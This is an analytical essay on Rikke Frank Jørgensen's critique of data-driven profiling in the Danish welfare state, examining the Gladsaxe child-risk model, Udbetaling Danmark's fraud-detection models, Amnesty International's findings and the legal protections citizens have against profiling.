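# Rikke Frank Jørgensen on datafication and algorithms in the Danish welfare state

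## Jørgensen's argument about data and power in the Danish state

Rikke Frank Jørgensen is a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, and studies how digital technology affects people's rights. Jørgensen also advises the Danish state, with a seat on the government's expert group on tech giants from 2022 and on the Danish Data Ethics Council from 2023, according to the institute's page on Jørgensen. Jørgensen's main account of that state is the article "Data and rights in the digital welfare state: the case of Denmark", published online in 2021 and in the journal *Information, Communication & Society* in 2023. In it, Jørgensen argues that Danish authorities are adopting the data methods of the technology companies, and that unless the approach changes, the result will be a technocracy that treats citizens as data points.

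Denmark suits the inquiry well. Each citizen has a ten-digit civil registration number that practically every public service uses, so an authority can trace one person through registers that other offices keep for other purposes. A 2012 law made digital mail from the authorities compulsory, and 95% of the population had signed up by 2025, according to Pors, Papazu and Hjelholt (2026) in *Borgeren i den digitale velfærdsstat*, a book on how citizens experience Danish digitalisation. Jørgensen's article cites the EU's Digital Economy and Society Index, which ranked Denmark first in Europe, and figures from Statistics Denmark in which 27% of the population had high trust and 49% moderate trust. It also cites a World Bank finding that e-government increases efficiency only where public institutions are already fairly strong.

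Denmark is something of a best case, with capable authorities and a mostly trusting public. If data use weakens citizens' position even there, bad administration can't be the whole explanation. But this conclusion doesn't automatically apply to countries where no single number links a person's records.

Datafication means turning people's lives and dealings with the state into data that someone can combine and analyse. A profiling model is an algorithm that estimates something about a person, such as their risk of fraud, from patterns in data about many people. *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes a nationwide Danish model that estimates how likely a person claiming unemployment benefit is to become long-term unemployed, using age, origin, education, previous jobs, unemployment history and any health indications. This is decision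 support, because an official sees the estimate and decides what to do. In a fully automated decision, no official assesses the case.

*Kunstig intelligens i velfærdssamfundet*, a 2024 essay by Helene Friis Ratner of Aarhus University and Jørgensen, reports that decision support is the more common form in Denmark. It quotes Marie Bjerre, then digitalisation minister, whose only red line for public AI was that a human makes the decision. Both systems in Jørgensen's article would pass that test because they are decision support, but her concerns start with what happens before anyone makes a decision.

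### Questions, material and theory

Jørgensen asks how state bodies use technology, whose interests it serves, and how it may benefit or disadvantage individuals. She examines two systems. The first is a model from Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, for finding vulnerable children early. The second is the central processing of benefits at Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out many of them. *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports that the authority's fraud-control algorithms can access data on millions of people, not all of whom receive benefits. Jørgensen also examines government digitalisation strategies, chiefly the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs.

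Jørgensen examines only two systems, and both are meant to detect problems, neglect in one case and cheating in the other. A study of automatic mail sorting would have given a different picture. Jørgensen calls the cases illustrative, which seems right, because they can show that a certain way of governing exists in Denmark but not how much of the public sector works that way.

The article draws on three bodies of theory. The first is surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model that collects data on behaviour in order to predict and influence it. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google record more about their users than they need to run the service, turn the surplus into predictions of what users will do, and sell those predictions, mostly to advertisers. Because predictions are most reliable when the company helps bring them about, she argues, companies also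 learn to steer people. The second, digital-era governance, examines how public administrations reorganise around digital systems, for instance by rejoining services that earlier reforms had split between agencies. The third, data politics, treats data collection as a way of creating power relations, and the people in the data as citizens who can make claims about its use. This third body of work gives the article most of its basis for discussing rights.

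Jørgensen cites Alston (2019) for the term "digital welfare state". His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* warned the UN General Assembly about welfare systems that use digital technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Jørgensen defines the term more neutrally and broadly, as a state whose authorities use digital technology to deliver services such as benefits, education and health care.

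The evidence also differs. Philip Alston drew on visits to the United States and the United Kingdom and on some 60 submissions from 34 countries, none of them from Denmark. His Danish example of risk scoring in child protection comes from an article in *Foreign Policy*. Alston also links digitisation to smaller welfare budgets, fewer recipients and harsher sanctions. Jørgensen does not make this link in her conclusion, and the danger she describes there could arise without welfare cuts.

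### From records to intervention

Jørgensen's argument starts from the vast quantities of data that Danish authorities process about individuals. Authorities combine these data across registers, use predictive analytics to find cases where they might intervene, such as suspected fraud or a vulnerable family, and can then act on the results. Each step gives them a reason to do more of the previous one, because a model that predicts poorly can lead them to look for more data. In its strategy, the government presents this almost as a law of nature, saying that the quality and volume of data determine how far one can go with AI.

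Jørgensen concludes the article by warning of a widening "information and power asymmetry" between individual and state. The think tank DataEthics reprinted this conclusion in *Risky Datafication in the State of Denmark* in June 2021. (DataEthics called the paper brilliant, but its praise is hardly independent, because Jørgensen has sat on its advisory board since 2018.) An authority with linked registers can see a person's income, address and family together and compare that person with everyone else, while the citizen sees none of the comparison. Alston likewise argues that citizens become more visible to governments without governments becoming more visible to them. Ratner and Jørgensen note, however, that the authorities themselves may struggle to keep track of which data they have gathered and how they use them, so the gap is not always between an uninformed citizen and a fully informed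 state.

The gap in power comes from what the state can do with a prediction. Alston adds that it appears first in welfare because recipients are poor and have little influence, so governments impose conditions and intrusions on them that better-off people would never accept.

The claim that citizens become "data points" is the hardest part to pin down, but Ratner and Jørgensen state it more exactly. They write that an authority using a profiling model comes to regard the citizen as a collection of statistically calculated risks. It can then intervene just because other people with similar case histories had bad outcomes, even if nothing in the citizen's own case warrants it. Alston likewise questions deciding an individual's rights on predictions from how a general population group behaves.

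Welfare administration has always sorted people into groups, but this only partly answers the criticism of risk scores. A pension age treats everyone born in the same year alike, but it is a rule passed by a parliament that anyone can read, and a citizen can show that the authority has applied it wrongly. A risk score rests on correlations that no legislature chose, and a person can't use a document to disprove the claim that "people like you often turn out badly". The score differs less from the hunch of an experienced caseworker, who also generalises from earlier families. The difference there is mainly scale and the fact that nobody can put questions to a score.

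Jørgensen presents these outcomes as avoidable. In the conclusion, she writes that the state's use of data analytics "can" end in a public kind of surveillance capitalism "unless" politicians clearly aim to avoid it. She is more certain in the abstract, where she writes that without a more critical and human-centric approach, the digital welfare state "will" advance a digital technocracy. Both versions treat surveillance as the default, which only a deliberate decision would change. This makes the thesis easier to test. Authorities that held back from profiling without political pressure would count against it, as would a declared human-centric policy that changed nothing in practice.

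### System-centric and human-centric government

Jørgensen concludes that the two cases show data-driven governance that is "system-centric rather than human-centric". System-centric government starts from the administration's goals, such as fewer wrong payments or faster casework, and looks for data that would help, whereas human-centric government starts from the person whose case it is, their rights and their ability to exercise them.

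A system-centric evaluation of a model that flags possible benefit fraud would measure how much money the agency recovers per hour of investigators' time. A human-centric evaluation would also cover how many honest recipients were investigated, whether they learned why, and whether they could object early enough to make a difference. A model that does well on money recovered could still do badly on these other measures.

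Jørgensen gave the AI strategy some credit for including human rights norms and ethical considerations, which she traced to the debate in the EU. She called it "an open question" whether Denmark would turn these into a rights-based approach, in which public technology is designed and judged by its effect on people's legal rights and their ability to use them.

The strategy's text supports this divided judgement. Its six ethical principles are self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. Under the strategy, AI should supplement human decisions and must not infringe fundamental rights, and people must remain responsible for decisions AI supports. The government also promised in it to create the Data Ethics Council on which Jørgensen now sits, a working group to examine whether existing law was adequate, and a pilot project on methods for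 using AI transparently in public decisions.

The same document calls data "the raw material of the future" and says that businesses, researchers and authorities need large datasets they can link across areas. Among its examples are municipalities that analyse data on education and age to target employment measures, better tools against benefit fraud, and case support at Udbetaling Danmark. (The public datasets it planned to release to companies were to hold no personal data.)

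The government's strategy justifies its focus on ethics on the grounds that a common ethical framework is a precondition for keeping Danes' trust and that responsible AI can give Danish companies a competitive edge. In 2017, 83% of Danes had confidence in how authorities managed personal information, and the government wanted 90% before 2024. Trust is a reasonable goal, but a government can raise it without giving people a better chance to contest decisions, and the strategy set a numerical target only for trust.

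In October 2021 the institute where Jørgensen works, the Institut for Menneskerettigheder, was more critical of such documents. Its overview note to *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler*, a report on profiling models that Jørgensen co-edited, found that the public digitalisation strategies do not discuss what algorithmic casework may mean for citizens' legal protection. The 2019 strategy does raise the question, but it responds with principles and a promise to monitor developments. *Metaphors at work* (2024), a study of the language in Danish digitalisation policy, reaches a conclusion close to the article's, that the government's metaphors are technology-centric, in contrast to the EU's declared human-centric goal. The initiatives that followed the strategy fit this conclusion. Ratner and Jørgensen list 187 million kroner for forty trials of AI in municipalities and regions, and then a task force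 that aims to free up 10,000 full-time posts, which measures success by the system's staff time even if some of the hours go back to citizens.

### How far the comparison with surveillance capitalism holds

Jørgensen concludes that the digital welfare state uses the same type of data analytics that technology giants use commercially, and that this may lead to similar data maximisation, profiling and, in the end, disempowerment. Her comparison of the techniques is well supported. The benefit agency's data unit expanded from three state databases to nine, with information on taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship, according to an investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site. The predictive methods are also similar. Ratner and Jørgensen point out that social media and streaming services profile each user against others with similar habits to guess what will hold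 their attention, and a welfare model compares case histories in much the same way.

The comparison with Zuboff is weaker on motive, which the article's conclusion does not discuss. In Zuboff's account, the whole system exists to produce predictions for sale. Udbetaling Danmark has no advertisers and aims to save money and pay the right people, so an accurate prediction is useful to it only when it can be used to stop a wrong payment or help a family. Influence on behaviour, which is central to Zuboff's account, also takes a different form. Platforms nudge users towards a purchase, whereas a fraud model is mostly used to detect fraud that has already happened, though people who know about it may well change their behaviour.

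Jørgensen also writes that the logic of surveillance capitalism "is now travelling to the public sector". Similar methods do not prove that the state learned them from companies. The Danish civil registration number dates from 1968, three decades before Google, and a state with linked registers had its own reasons to start making predictions. The state could plausibly have borrowed methods through programmes that bring technology companies into public administration, such as the Danish govtech programme the article refers to. Still, it is safer to say only that the state has come to do something similar, and most of Jørgensen's argument about rights depends only on that claim.

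The state is more worrying than the platforms on two other points, coercion and the difficulty of leaving. Jørgensen stresses the first point, that the state has both the power and the means to intervene directly in people's lives. A platform cannot, for example, withhold anyone's child benefit. The state's systems are also harder to leave than Facebook, which people can quit with some inconvenience. Pors and colleagues note that about 5% of Danes are exempt from digital post, but the exemption changes how they receive letters and does not remove them from the registers. Avoiding the state's digital systems can also mean going without benefits. The same book cites a survey from November 2025 in which 7% of the population, nearly 400,000 people, gave up applying for benefits they were entitled to because they had to do it digitally.

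However, while a company can largely write its own terms of service, a Danish authority needs a statutory basis before it may process data or make a decision in a given way, and people can challenge its decisions in court. Pors and colleagues describe a 66-year-old man on sick leave from a salt warehouse who lost part of his sickness benefit in 2020 because he had missed a deadline in his digital mailbox. In 2025 the Western High Court concluded that a lack of digital skills is a reasonable excuse for missing such a deadline. His case did not involve profiling, but it shows a kind of remedy that platform users seldom have. The protection still depends on the statutes, though, and parliament can pass a law allowing more data matching without making the matching any less intrusive.

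Much therefore depends on the political choice in Jørgensen's "unless", and Pors and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They argue that Danish governments have presented digitalisation as a technical necessity instead of a choice, which makes the shifts in power harder to see and debate. Voters can hardly reject a policy that nobody presents as a choice. Even so, the share of Danes who feel that digitalisation benefits citizens fell from 58% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, though the survey asked about digitalisation in general, not profiling models.

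## How two Danish systems score families and benefit recipients

Jørgensen's two cases differ greatly in size. The Gladsaxe model was a municipal pilot that ended after about a year, whereas the benefit agency Udbetaling Danmark paid out about 241 billion kroner to some 2.4 million people in 2021. The evidence is also uneven, because much of what outsiders know about the agency's models became public after Jørgensen's article.

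### The Gladsaxe model

The municipality of Gladsaxe hoped to intervene before families reached a crisis. In 2018, it piloted a machine-learning model to predict which children were at risk, according to *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty International's investigation of Danish benefit control. The model combined data on unemployment, health care and social conditions, and used more than 200 risk indicators.

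Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, cites AlgorithmWatch's work for the weights of four indicators. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300.

Suppose a mother is being treated for depression, has lost her job and has forgotten one of her son's dental appointments. Her family scores 3,000 + 500 + 300 = 3,800 points. An unemployed father who has missed one doctor's appointment and one dental appointment gives his family a score of 500 + 1,000 + 300 = 1,800. He has every item on the list except a diagnosis, yet his family scores far below the 3,000 points for a diagnosis alone. A diagnosis also usually means that someone has sought help, and on these weights a parent with the same illness who never saw a doctor would get no points for it.

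The four weights come without a threshold, so it is unclear whether either total is high or low. It is also unclear whether a second missed appointment counted again, whether any of the other indicators could lower a score, and whether a person chose the weights or a computer derived them from past cases.

Gladsaxe asked for an exemption from the rules to combine the data. The plan came to a halt in 2018, but the municipality kept developing the model, and the project ended only in 2019, after strong public criticism of its intrusion into privacy. Since Gladsaxe asked for an exemption, it presumably knew from the start that it lacked a legal basis. Its continued development of the model after the halt suggests that it saw this obstacle as temporary.

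The public at least debated the points system for families. Alfter (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, noted that many automated systems in Danish administration get no wider public discussion. A system that counts a forgotten dental appointment against a family is easy to understand and object to, while the benefit agency's models are much harder to picture.

### How Udbetaling Danmark finds its cases

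Parliament created Udbetaling Danmark in 2012 to take over paying benefits from the municipalities. The government expected this to cut administrative costs by 35%, but Kayser-Bril reports that officials in several municipalities disputed the figure. The authority has no employees of its own. ATP, Denmark's largest pension company, supplies its staff and IT and designs its fraud models, some of them with the IT company NNIT.

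The data-mining unit came later and had origins that were as much political as technical. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED traced them in a 2023 investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished that year as *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare*. The consultancy Deloitte, working for the finance ministry, had estimated that risk scoring could save €126 million in the short term. In 2015 all the major parties backed a law that let the agency store data on millions of people, use other authorities' databases and set up the unit. Its first head, Annika Jacobsen, came from an IT job in finance and told the reporters, "I'm here to catch cheaters."

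Besides the registers of taxes, homes, cars and family ties, Amnesty International lists registers of companies, VAT, student grants, and sickness and cash benefits, and health data from the regions. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment, answering for the employment ministry, replied that Udbetaling Danmark may only collect and cross-reference non-sensitive personal data, which seems to conflict with the inclusion of health data on Amnesty's list.

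In early 2019 a man who received no benefits found that the agency held a lot of information about him because of a housing benefit case, and he complained to the Danish Data Protection Authority. Kayser-Bril reports that the regulator found the blanket collection of data on recipients' relatives unlawful. The agency refused to comply, arguing that the collection was necessary and proportionate for fraud control. The regulator reopened the case in 2020, and that March the agency reported that it had deleted the data. The ruling covered only housing benefit, and it is unclear whether the agency changed its practice elsewhere. In 2018 the government had also tried to give the agency access to data on electricity consumption, but it withdrew the bill after a public outcry.

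The fraud models run on people who already receive a benefit, after a caseworker has found them eligible. They estimate the risk of fraud or error in each case, rather than only checking income against a limit. The cases with the highest estimates go on an *undringsliste*, a list of things to wonder about, and investigators at the agency or in a municipality decide which to open.

Models are one source of cases, alongside tips from neighbours and reports from other authorities. Agency staff told Amnesty International that they handle 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, around 1,800 of which come from the models. They would like more cases from the models, but the law requires them to take the cases that others send in.

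### What the models look for

In 2019 the agency was using about 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International obtained redacted documents on four of them. Its research ran from May 2022 to April 2024 and included 34 interviews, two focus groups of people with disabilities, and freedom-of-information requests. The agency refused access to code and data, saying that the data were sensitive and that knowledge of the models would help people evade them.

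"Fictitious Employment" is a model for detecting people who have arranged a sham job to qualify for maternity benefit. It uses a method called naive Bayes, which compares how common each characteristic is among known fraud cases and among other cases, and combines the results into one probability. The inputs are sensible and include the length of the contract, a pay rise shortly before the leave and whether a relative owns the company. But the model was trained on only about 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016, so two or three unusual ones could noticeably change which characteristics count as suspicious.

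"Really Single" checks people who receive the higher child allowance or pension supplement for single people. It has no need for known fraudsters. An isolation forest, the method it uses, splits the recipients again and again on inputs such as income, size of home and length of stay in an area. Someone who ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual, and the model treats being unusual as a reason for suspicion. ("Unusual Sickness Absence", the third model, likewise looks for odd patterns, by grouping similar cases.)

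But people can have unusual living arrangements for many honest reasons. Amnesty cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 41% of those from Pakistan. One pensioner in its focus groups, married for 46 years, had to confirm in writing that he was still married after his wife moved to a nursing home because of her disability. His letter came from the municipality and his account doesn't link it to the model, but it shows how a check on an unusual household can feel to the person being checked.

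The agency rejected the finding that the models have built-in discriminatory structures, but did not go into detail. It also stressed that it makes no automated decisions against a citizen, which would be illegal, and that a caseworker must review each case before it acts. Jacobsen had made the same point to the reporters in 2023: "You are not guilty just because we point you out."

### Model Abroad and the 90% figure

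"Model Abroad" looks for pensioners who have left Denmark without telling the authorities. It uses data such as entries and exits, citizenship, property, bank accounts and income to estimate how strongly each person is tied to other countries. According to the documents, the search concentrates on people with medium or strong ties to a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), then picks out those whose living conditions seem most odd. Whether a person's ties count as "strong" depends on how the other recipients score.

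Amnesty International regards this as direct discrimination because citizenship is an input. The agency replied that ties to Denmark weigh more than any ties abroad, and that the control picks out only people with weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties to another country. It also said that citizenship has a low weight and can never by itself produce more than a weak tie.

If that is right, a foreign passport alone cannot put anyone on the list, but it can still affect the result for someone near the boundary. Take two pensioners with the same travel, property and bank accounts, one a Danish citizen and the other Turkish. The Turkish citizen has a somewhat higher score and may be the only one to reach "medium". A low weight makes this rarer but still possible. An agency official defended the input by saying that foreign citizens have more reason to move home when they retire.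 Alston questions this kind of inference from group to individual.

Amnesty suggests that the agency could check tax residence instead, as a simpler and less intrusive measure. This seems inadequate, because the agency is trying to find people who have left the country without telling any authority, and they may well still be tax residents on paper.

The agency gave Amnesty these figures for 2023:

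| Model | Cases received by the control team | Cases opened | Cases where a benefit stopped or fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Model Abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Fictitious Employment and income during parental leave | 491 | 207 | 72 |

The widely reported 90% figure comes from the middle row. Thirty-six is about 10% of 351, so Amnesty concluded that almost 90% of the cases opened led to no further action. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024), a story from the news agency AFP, restated this as 90% of cases not being fraudulent.

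The data don't fully support either version. The agency warned that a case opened in one year may end in another, so some of the 351 may still have been open at the end of 2023, and some of the 36 may date from 2022. If the caseload was fairly steady, the ratio is still a reasonable estimate, but a sharp rise in new cases during 2023 would make the model look worse than it was. The 36 also include honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the share of proven fraud could be lower than 10%.

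Even if the 90% figure is correct, the model could still be useful. If one pensioner in a hundred had moved abroad without reporting it, random checks would find one case per hundred investigations, and the model would find about ten. If one in ten had moved, the model would do no better than random checks. The figures the agency supplied don't include the results of random checks, which would be needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. At that rate, for each payment corrected, around nine other people went through an investigation that changed nothing.

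The table also shows that investigators declined to open 160 of the 511 Model Abroad cases and more than half of the parental leave cases, so they were not simply approving every case they received. These figures are better evidence for the main safeguard, human review, than the agency's general assurances are. But the safeguard has limits, since most of the people whose cases investigators did open under Model Abroad apparently had nothing to correct.

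### The wider record on fraud control

According to the 2023 investigation, the data-mining unit as a whole selected nearly 50,000 cases in 2022, of which 4,000, or 8%, led to some form of punishment. The unit recovered €23.1 million on an annual budget of €3.1 million. The number of cases is far larger than the 1,800 a year that agency staff described to Amnesty, so the two figures must refer to different things. The unit also supplies municipalities, which may explain part of the gap.

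Jacobsen defends the work by arguing that preventing errors and fraud maintains trust in the welfare state, and that algorithms are fairer than the alternatives. She told the reporters that 14% of the cases local officials chose to investigate in 2017 came from anonymous tips and 26% came from her unit. These figures don't measure how often each source was right. She argues more convincingly that random checks burden people whom nobody has any reason to suspect. She also wants to run checks when people first apply, so that fewer of them face a large repayment later, which would help honest people who have made a mistake.

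Those who receive the cases are less impressed. Morten Bruun Jonassen, who leads Copenhagen's control team, told the reporters that only a "very small" number of its cases involve fraud and that the flagged cases had not improved. An official from the city's control unit told Amnesty International that the models were not very useful, and thought people without casework experience had made them. Copenhagen may not be typical, since its team takes a softer approach than many others. In the data-mining unit's own 2022 survey, municipal officials rated their satisfaction with the unit between 4 and 5 out of 7.

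The agency's strongest argument is its duty to pay the right amount, but that duty also covers people who get too little. Kayser-Bril reports that in 2015 Udbetaling Danmark wrongly cut housing benefit for 325,000 households because it had applied a provision from a bill that parliament never passed. The agency corrected the error within months. It is unclear whether its automated checks also detect underpayments, and the four models that Amnesty examined are all meant to detect money paid out wrongly.

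### What came to light after 2021

When Jørgensen's article appeared, the Gladsaxe dispute, the register links and the regulator's ruling on relatives' data were already public. They were enough to support her conclusion that both systems started from the administration's goals. The later investigations added the inputs, including citizenship and household patterns, and some figures on how the cases ended. (They are not wholly independent of Jørgensen's work, since Amnesty cites the article and interviewed an official from her institute, but the 2023 figures came from the agency.)

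Udbetaling Danmark told Amnesty International that it measures the quality of its models by the share of cases that the control team finds suitable for further processing. A case therefore counts as a success once investigators open it, even if the recipient turns out to have done nothing wrong. This measure is perhaps the best evidence yet for calling the system "system-centric".

Its fairness test has a similar gap. Agency staff said they try to keep the true positive rate, the share of actual fraud and error that a model finds, roughly equal across demographic groups. If a model found six of ten wrongful payments in each of two groups, the rates would be equal even if it flagged 20 honest people in one group and 200 in the other. It is also unclear how staff could run this test, because the agency told Amnesty that it holds no demographic data on the people its models assess and overwrites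 old high-risk cases.

The later evidence makes unequal treatment more plausible but doesn't measure it. In 2024 Amnesty asked Denmark to ban citizenship data from risk scoring and to pause the system until the agency could show that it was not social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. The agency denied that the system was social scoring. By June 2026 Amnesty was calling for a general ban on risk profiling, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and that measures of algorithmic fairness give only an illusion of clarity. The Danish figures can't support such a broad claim, because Amnesty never got the data it needed to compare how often the models flag honest people in different groups.

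## Where profiling puts citizens' rights at risk

Most of a citizen's rights in Danish administrative law are tied to a decision, but a profiling model can affect someone long before an official makes one. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms process cases"), the 2021 report from Institut for Menneskerettigheder, therefore also covers what authorities do before they open a case. The report applies administrative law, data protection law and the ban on discrimination as they stood in 2021. Lawmakers had written only one of these rules with profiling models in mind. Marya Akhtar wrote most of the report, and Jørgensen edited it with Akhtar, co-wrote the first chapter and contributed to chapters 4 to 8.

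For example, a woman might live with her son and receive the higher child allowance for single parents. If her brother moves in, the registers will show an adult man at her address.

### Before there is a case

Udbetaling Danmark typically runs its models once a week. If a model rates a citizen's case as high-risk, the list for investigators shows the case number and a general description of the variables, but not the citizen's name. According to Institut for Menneskerettigheder, a caseworker sees who the citizen is only after choosing to select the case. The caseworker must then tell the citizen about the check, and must write again if it finds nothing.

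The citizen therefore learns that someone is checking her, but not necessarily why. The duty to give reasons applies to decisions, and the institute doubts that authorities would feel obliged to explain a model used only to select people for investigation. Unequal treatment can start with that selection, and she has no clear right to ask why the agency chose her and not her neighbour.

Outside fraud control, people may not even be told that an authority is reusing their data. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, normally bars authorities from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Danish government can set this rule aside by executive order if it consults the data protection regulator and a majority of parliament's legal affairs committee does not object. Authorities then no longer have to tell citizens about the new use, unless its purpose is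 control. Someone suspected of fraud therefore has a stronger right to be notified than a family whose data go into a model meant to offer help. During work on the law in 2017, the justice minister told parliament that the exception would make a nationwide version of the Gladsaxe model possible.

This makes Danish surveys on trust hard to interpret. The 2017 question about personal information and the 2025 question about the benefits of digitalisation are too different to show a trend. Neither shows how many people knew that authorities use their data for profiling, and those who didn't know can't have meant to approve of it. Ratner and Jørgensen cite a 2023 survey by the data protection regulator in which about one in four authorities used AI. The authorities themselves had trouble judging what counted as AI and whether it processed specially protected data.

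### The data and the errors

Before an authority decides a case, it must establish the relevant facts, and a decision made without doing so may be invalid. Under the GDPR, the authority may use only the data it needs. But models usually improve with data on more people and more variables, and developers can't normally tell whether a variable matters until they have trained the model. The law therefore requires them to justify using the data before they know whether it will help.

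Gladsaxe had this problem. It had only 117 known cases of vulnerable children aged up to six, tests pointed to too many errors, and one remedy it considered was to add data from health visitors and the municipal drug treatment centre. (The institute describes a decision tree with 44 variables that never got a threshold, which is hard to square with the points system in other accounts.)

The regulator has rejected technical convenience as an excuse. In 2019 it criticised the phone company TDC for logging the location of all mobile data traffic. The law required this only for picture messages, but TDC's system could not log them separately. The same principle applies to public authorities, though they have some leeway in judging which facts a case needs.

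The woman can ask the authority to correct a wrong entry in a register, but she can't do the same for the old cases that the model learned from. If investigators used to pursue one group harder than others, the model may learn to pick out that group, and the cases it then produces go into the next round of training. Udbetaling Danmark uses the results of investigations to reduce the number of honest people its models flag, but those results can't show whom the models missed. Institut for Menneskerettigheder suggests also checking some cases at random, so that part of the new data doesn't depend on the model. Random checks are fairly harmless for tax returns, but imprisoning people at random to improve a dataset would be unacceptable.

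An overall error rate is also of little use when the cases a model looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recipients get money they aren't entitled to. A model that flags nobody makes 100 errors, a rate of 0.1%. Another model finds all 100 but also flags 1,000 people who were paid correctly, so its error rate is 1%. The second model has the higher error rate, but only it finds any overpayments. It also sends ten correctly paid people to the investigators for every one who was overpaid.

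Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding who should bear the errors. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment set it at 60% in its model for the newly unemployed, because it considered wrongly labelling someone as at risk of long-term unemployment worse than missing someone who was. That seems reasonable for a label that may stay with a jobseeker. In child protection, the same choice would mean overlooking more children in danger.

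### The citizen's reply and the authority's reasons

If the caseworker pursues the case, the woman will typically get a letter asking for more information. She has a right to comment on the facts before the authority decides against her, and her reply must be able to change the outcome. The parliamentary ombudsman has found that authorities overlook this right when an IT system automatically fetches information from registers and earlier cases. The ombudsman also warned that automated systems build on the typical case and may miss unusual facts. The model may have no variable for a fact such as a brother who needed somewhere to live, so her explanation helps only if the caseworker gives it proper weight against the score.

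How much discretion a caseworker has depends on the rule. A condition such as "more than 250 days a year" has one right answer, while "most of the year" calls for judgement. Whether two adults live as a couple seems closer to the second kind. Where parliament has left room for judgement, an authority must assess each case individually and may not replace that assessment with a fixed rule of its own. So a caseworker who simply followed the score could break the law even if the score was right.

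A decision against the woman must state the rules behind it and, where the authority used its judgement, the main considerations. Institut for Menneskerettigheder believes these include the model's estimate if it weighed heavily in the decision. Explaining the estimate is harder. One method is to find the smallest change in her data that would have changed the result, such as a smaller flat. She would understand that, but there are usually many such changes, and naming only one wrongly suggests that the result had a single cause. Some correlations are also statistically reliable but make no sense to anyone. Developers can identify them, but she can't foresee them when she arranges her life, and she would struggle to argue against them.

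She might instead ask about the model itself. The institute distinguishes information on how a model reaches its results from information on its training, quality, use and supervision. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information" about a model's logic only when the decision is fully automated. She doesn't have this right because a caseworker, whose involvement is supposed to protect her, decides her case. Danish law on access to documents may give her some information, but it has exceptions for internal working documents, control work and suppliers' trade secrets. In 2021 neither the courts nor legal scholars had settled how it applied to profiling models.

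### Why discrimination is hard to prove

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or disability. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages people with such a characteristic. To show that a model discriminates directly, someone must find out how the characteristic affects its results, as Amnesty International tried to do with citizenship in "Model Abroad". Showing indirect discrimination requires comparing how the whole model treats different groups. If the woman belonged to a minority in which adult siblings often live together, a variable for adults at the same address could count against her even if the model didn't use ethnicity.

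A citizen can't tell from her own file whether she has been discriminated against, because it contains nobody to compare her with. The authority may not be able to tell either, because a test for discrimination often needs data on ethnicity and disability, and the GDPR restricts their use. Udbetaling Danmark says it doesn't hold such data. According to Institut for Menneskerettigheder, the complexity of the models also makes discrimination hard for regulators and courts to detect. EU equality law covers only some areas of public casework, although the Danish principle of treating like cases alike applies more widely.

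### Acting on other people's cases

Even if the data were correct, the authority listened to her and the model treated every group equally, Ratner and Jørgensen's central objection would still be that the state may act on other people's cases and not on hers. She can explain her brother, but she can't comment on thousands of strangers' files. The right to be heard is based on the assumption that the authority's reasons for acting concern her, but here they mostly concern other people.

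They add that sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, combined with other indicators, may determine whether the state classifies someone as high-risk. Because the state then acts before anything has gone wrong, its predictions are hard to disprove. If a family gets help and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the help worked or the prediction was false.

Random checks also start without anything in the person's file, and few people would call them unjust. Unlike profiling, however, they imply no suspicion and spread the burden evenly, while a score concentrates it on people who resemble those caught before. A lot also depends on whether the authority uses a prediction only to decide which files a caseworker looks at, or also as evidence once a file is open. The objection to profiling is therefore much weaker if caseworkers can look at the person's own circumstances and put the score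 aside.

### What happens when a human makes the decision

Ratner and Jørgensen argue that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard, because working with a model changes professional judgement. The model may support that judgement like a colleague or restrict it like an instrument of control, and they think staff's experience of it depends largely on organisation, culture and management. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to give a system's suggestion too much weight, and confirmation bias, which they define as giving the suggestion more or less weight depending on whether it agrees with the caseworker's first impression.

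Institut for Menneskerettigheder uses "confirmation bias" in an almost opposite sense, for a caseworker who first forms a view and then adjusts it towards the model's. It uses "anchoring effect" for the influence of a score that the caseworker sees before forming a view. Some people also trust models too little. These tendencies affect human review in different ways. A caseworker who defers too easily to the model adds little protection, while one who accepts only scores that match their own view may become more certain of a mistake. EU guidance requires human review to be meaningful and the reviewer to have the power to change the result, but in 2021 it was still unclear what "meaningful" meant.

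A Danish child protection trial offers some evidence on how caseworkers respond to an algorithm's risk scores. Municipalities received 138,088 reports of concern about children in 2019, and staff must make a first assessment of each within 24 hours. A Danish research team built a tool called Decision Support to help them and tested it on 208 cases in Silkeborg and Hjørring from November 2018 to February 2019. Social workers gave each child a risk score from 1 to 10, saw the tool's score on a scale from green to red, and could then change their own.

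*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024), a later audit of the tool, found that social workers changed their own score in 21% of cases after seeing the tool's. One social worker gave a 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's 10. Another gave a 9 to a two-year-old on suspicion of neglect and kept it after seeing the tool's 1.

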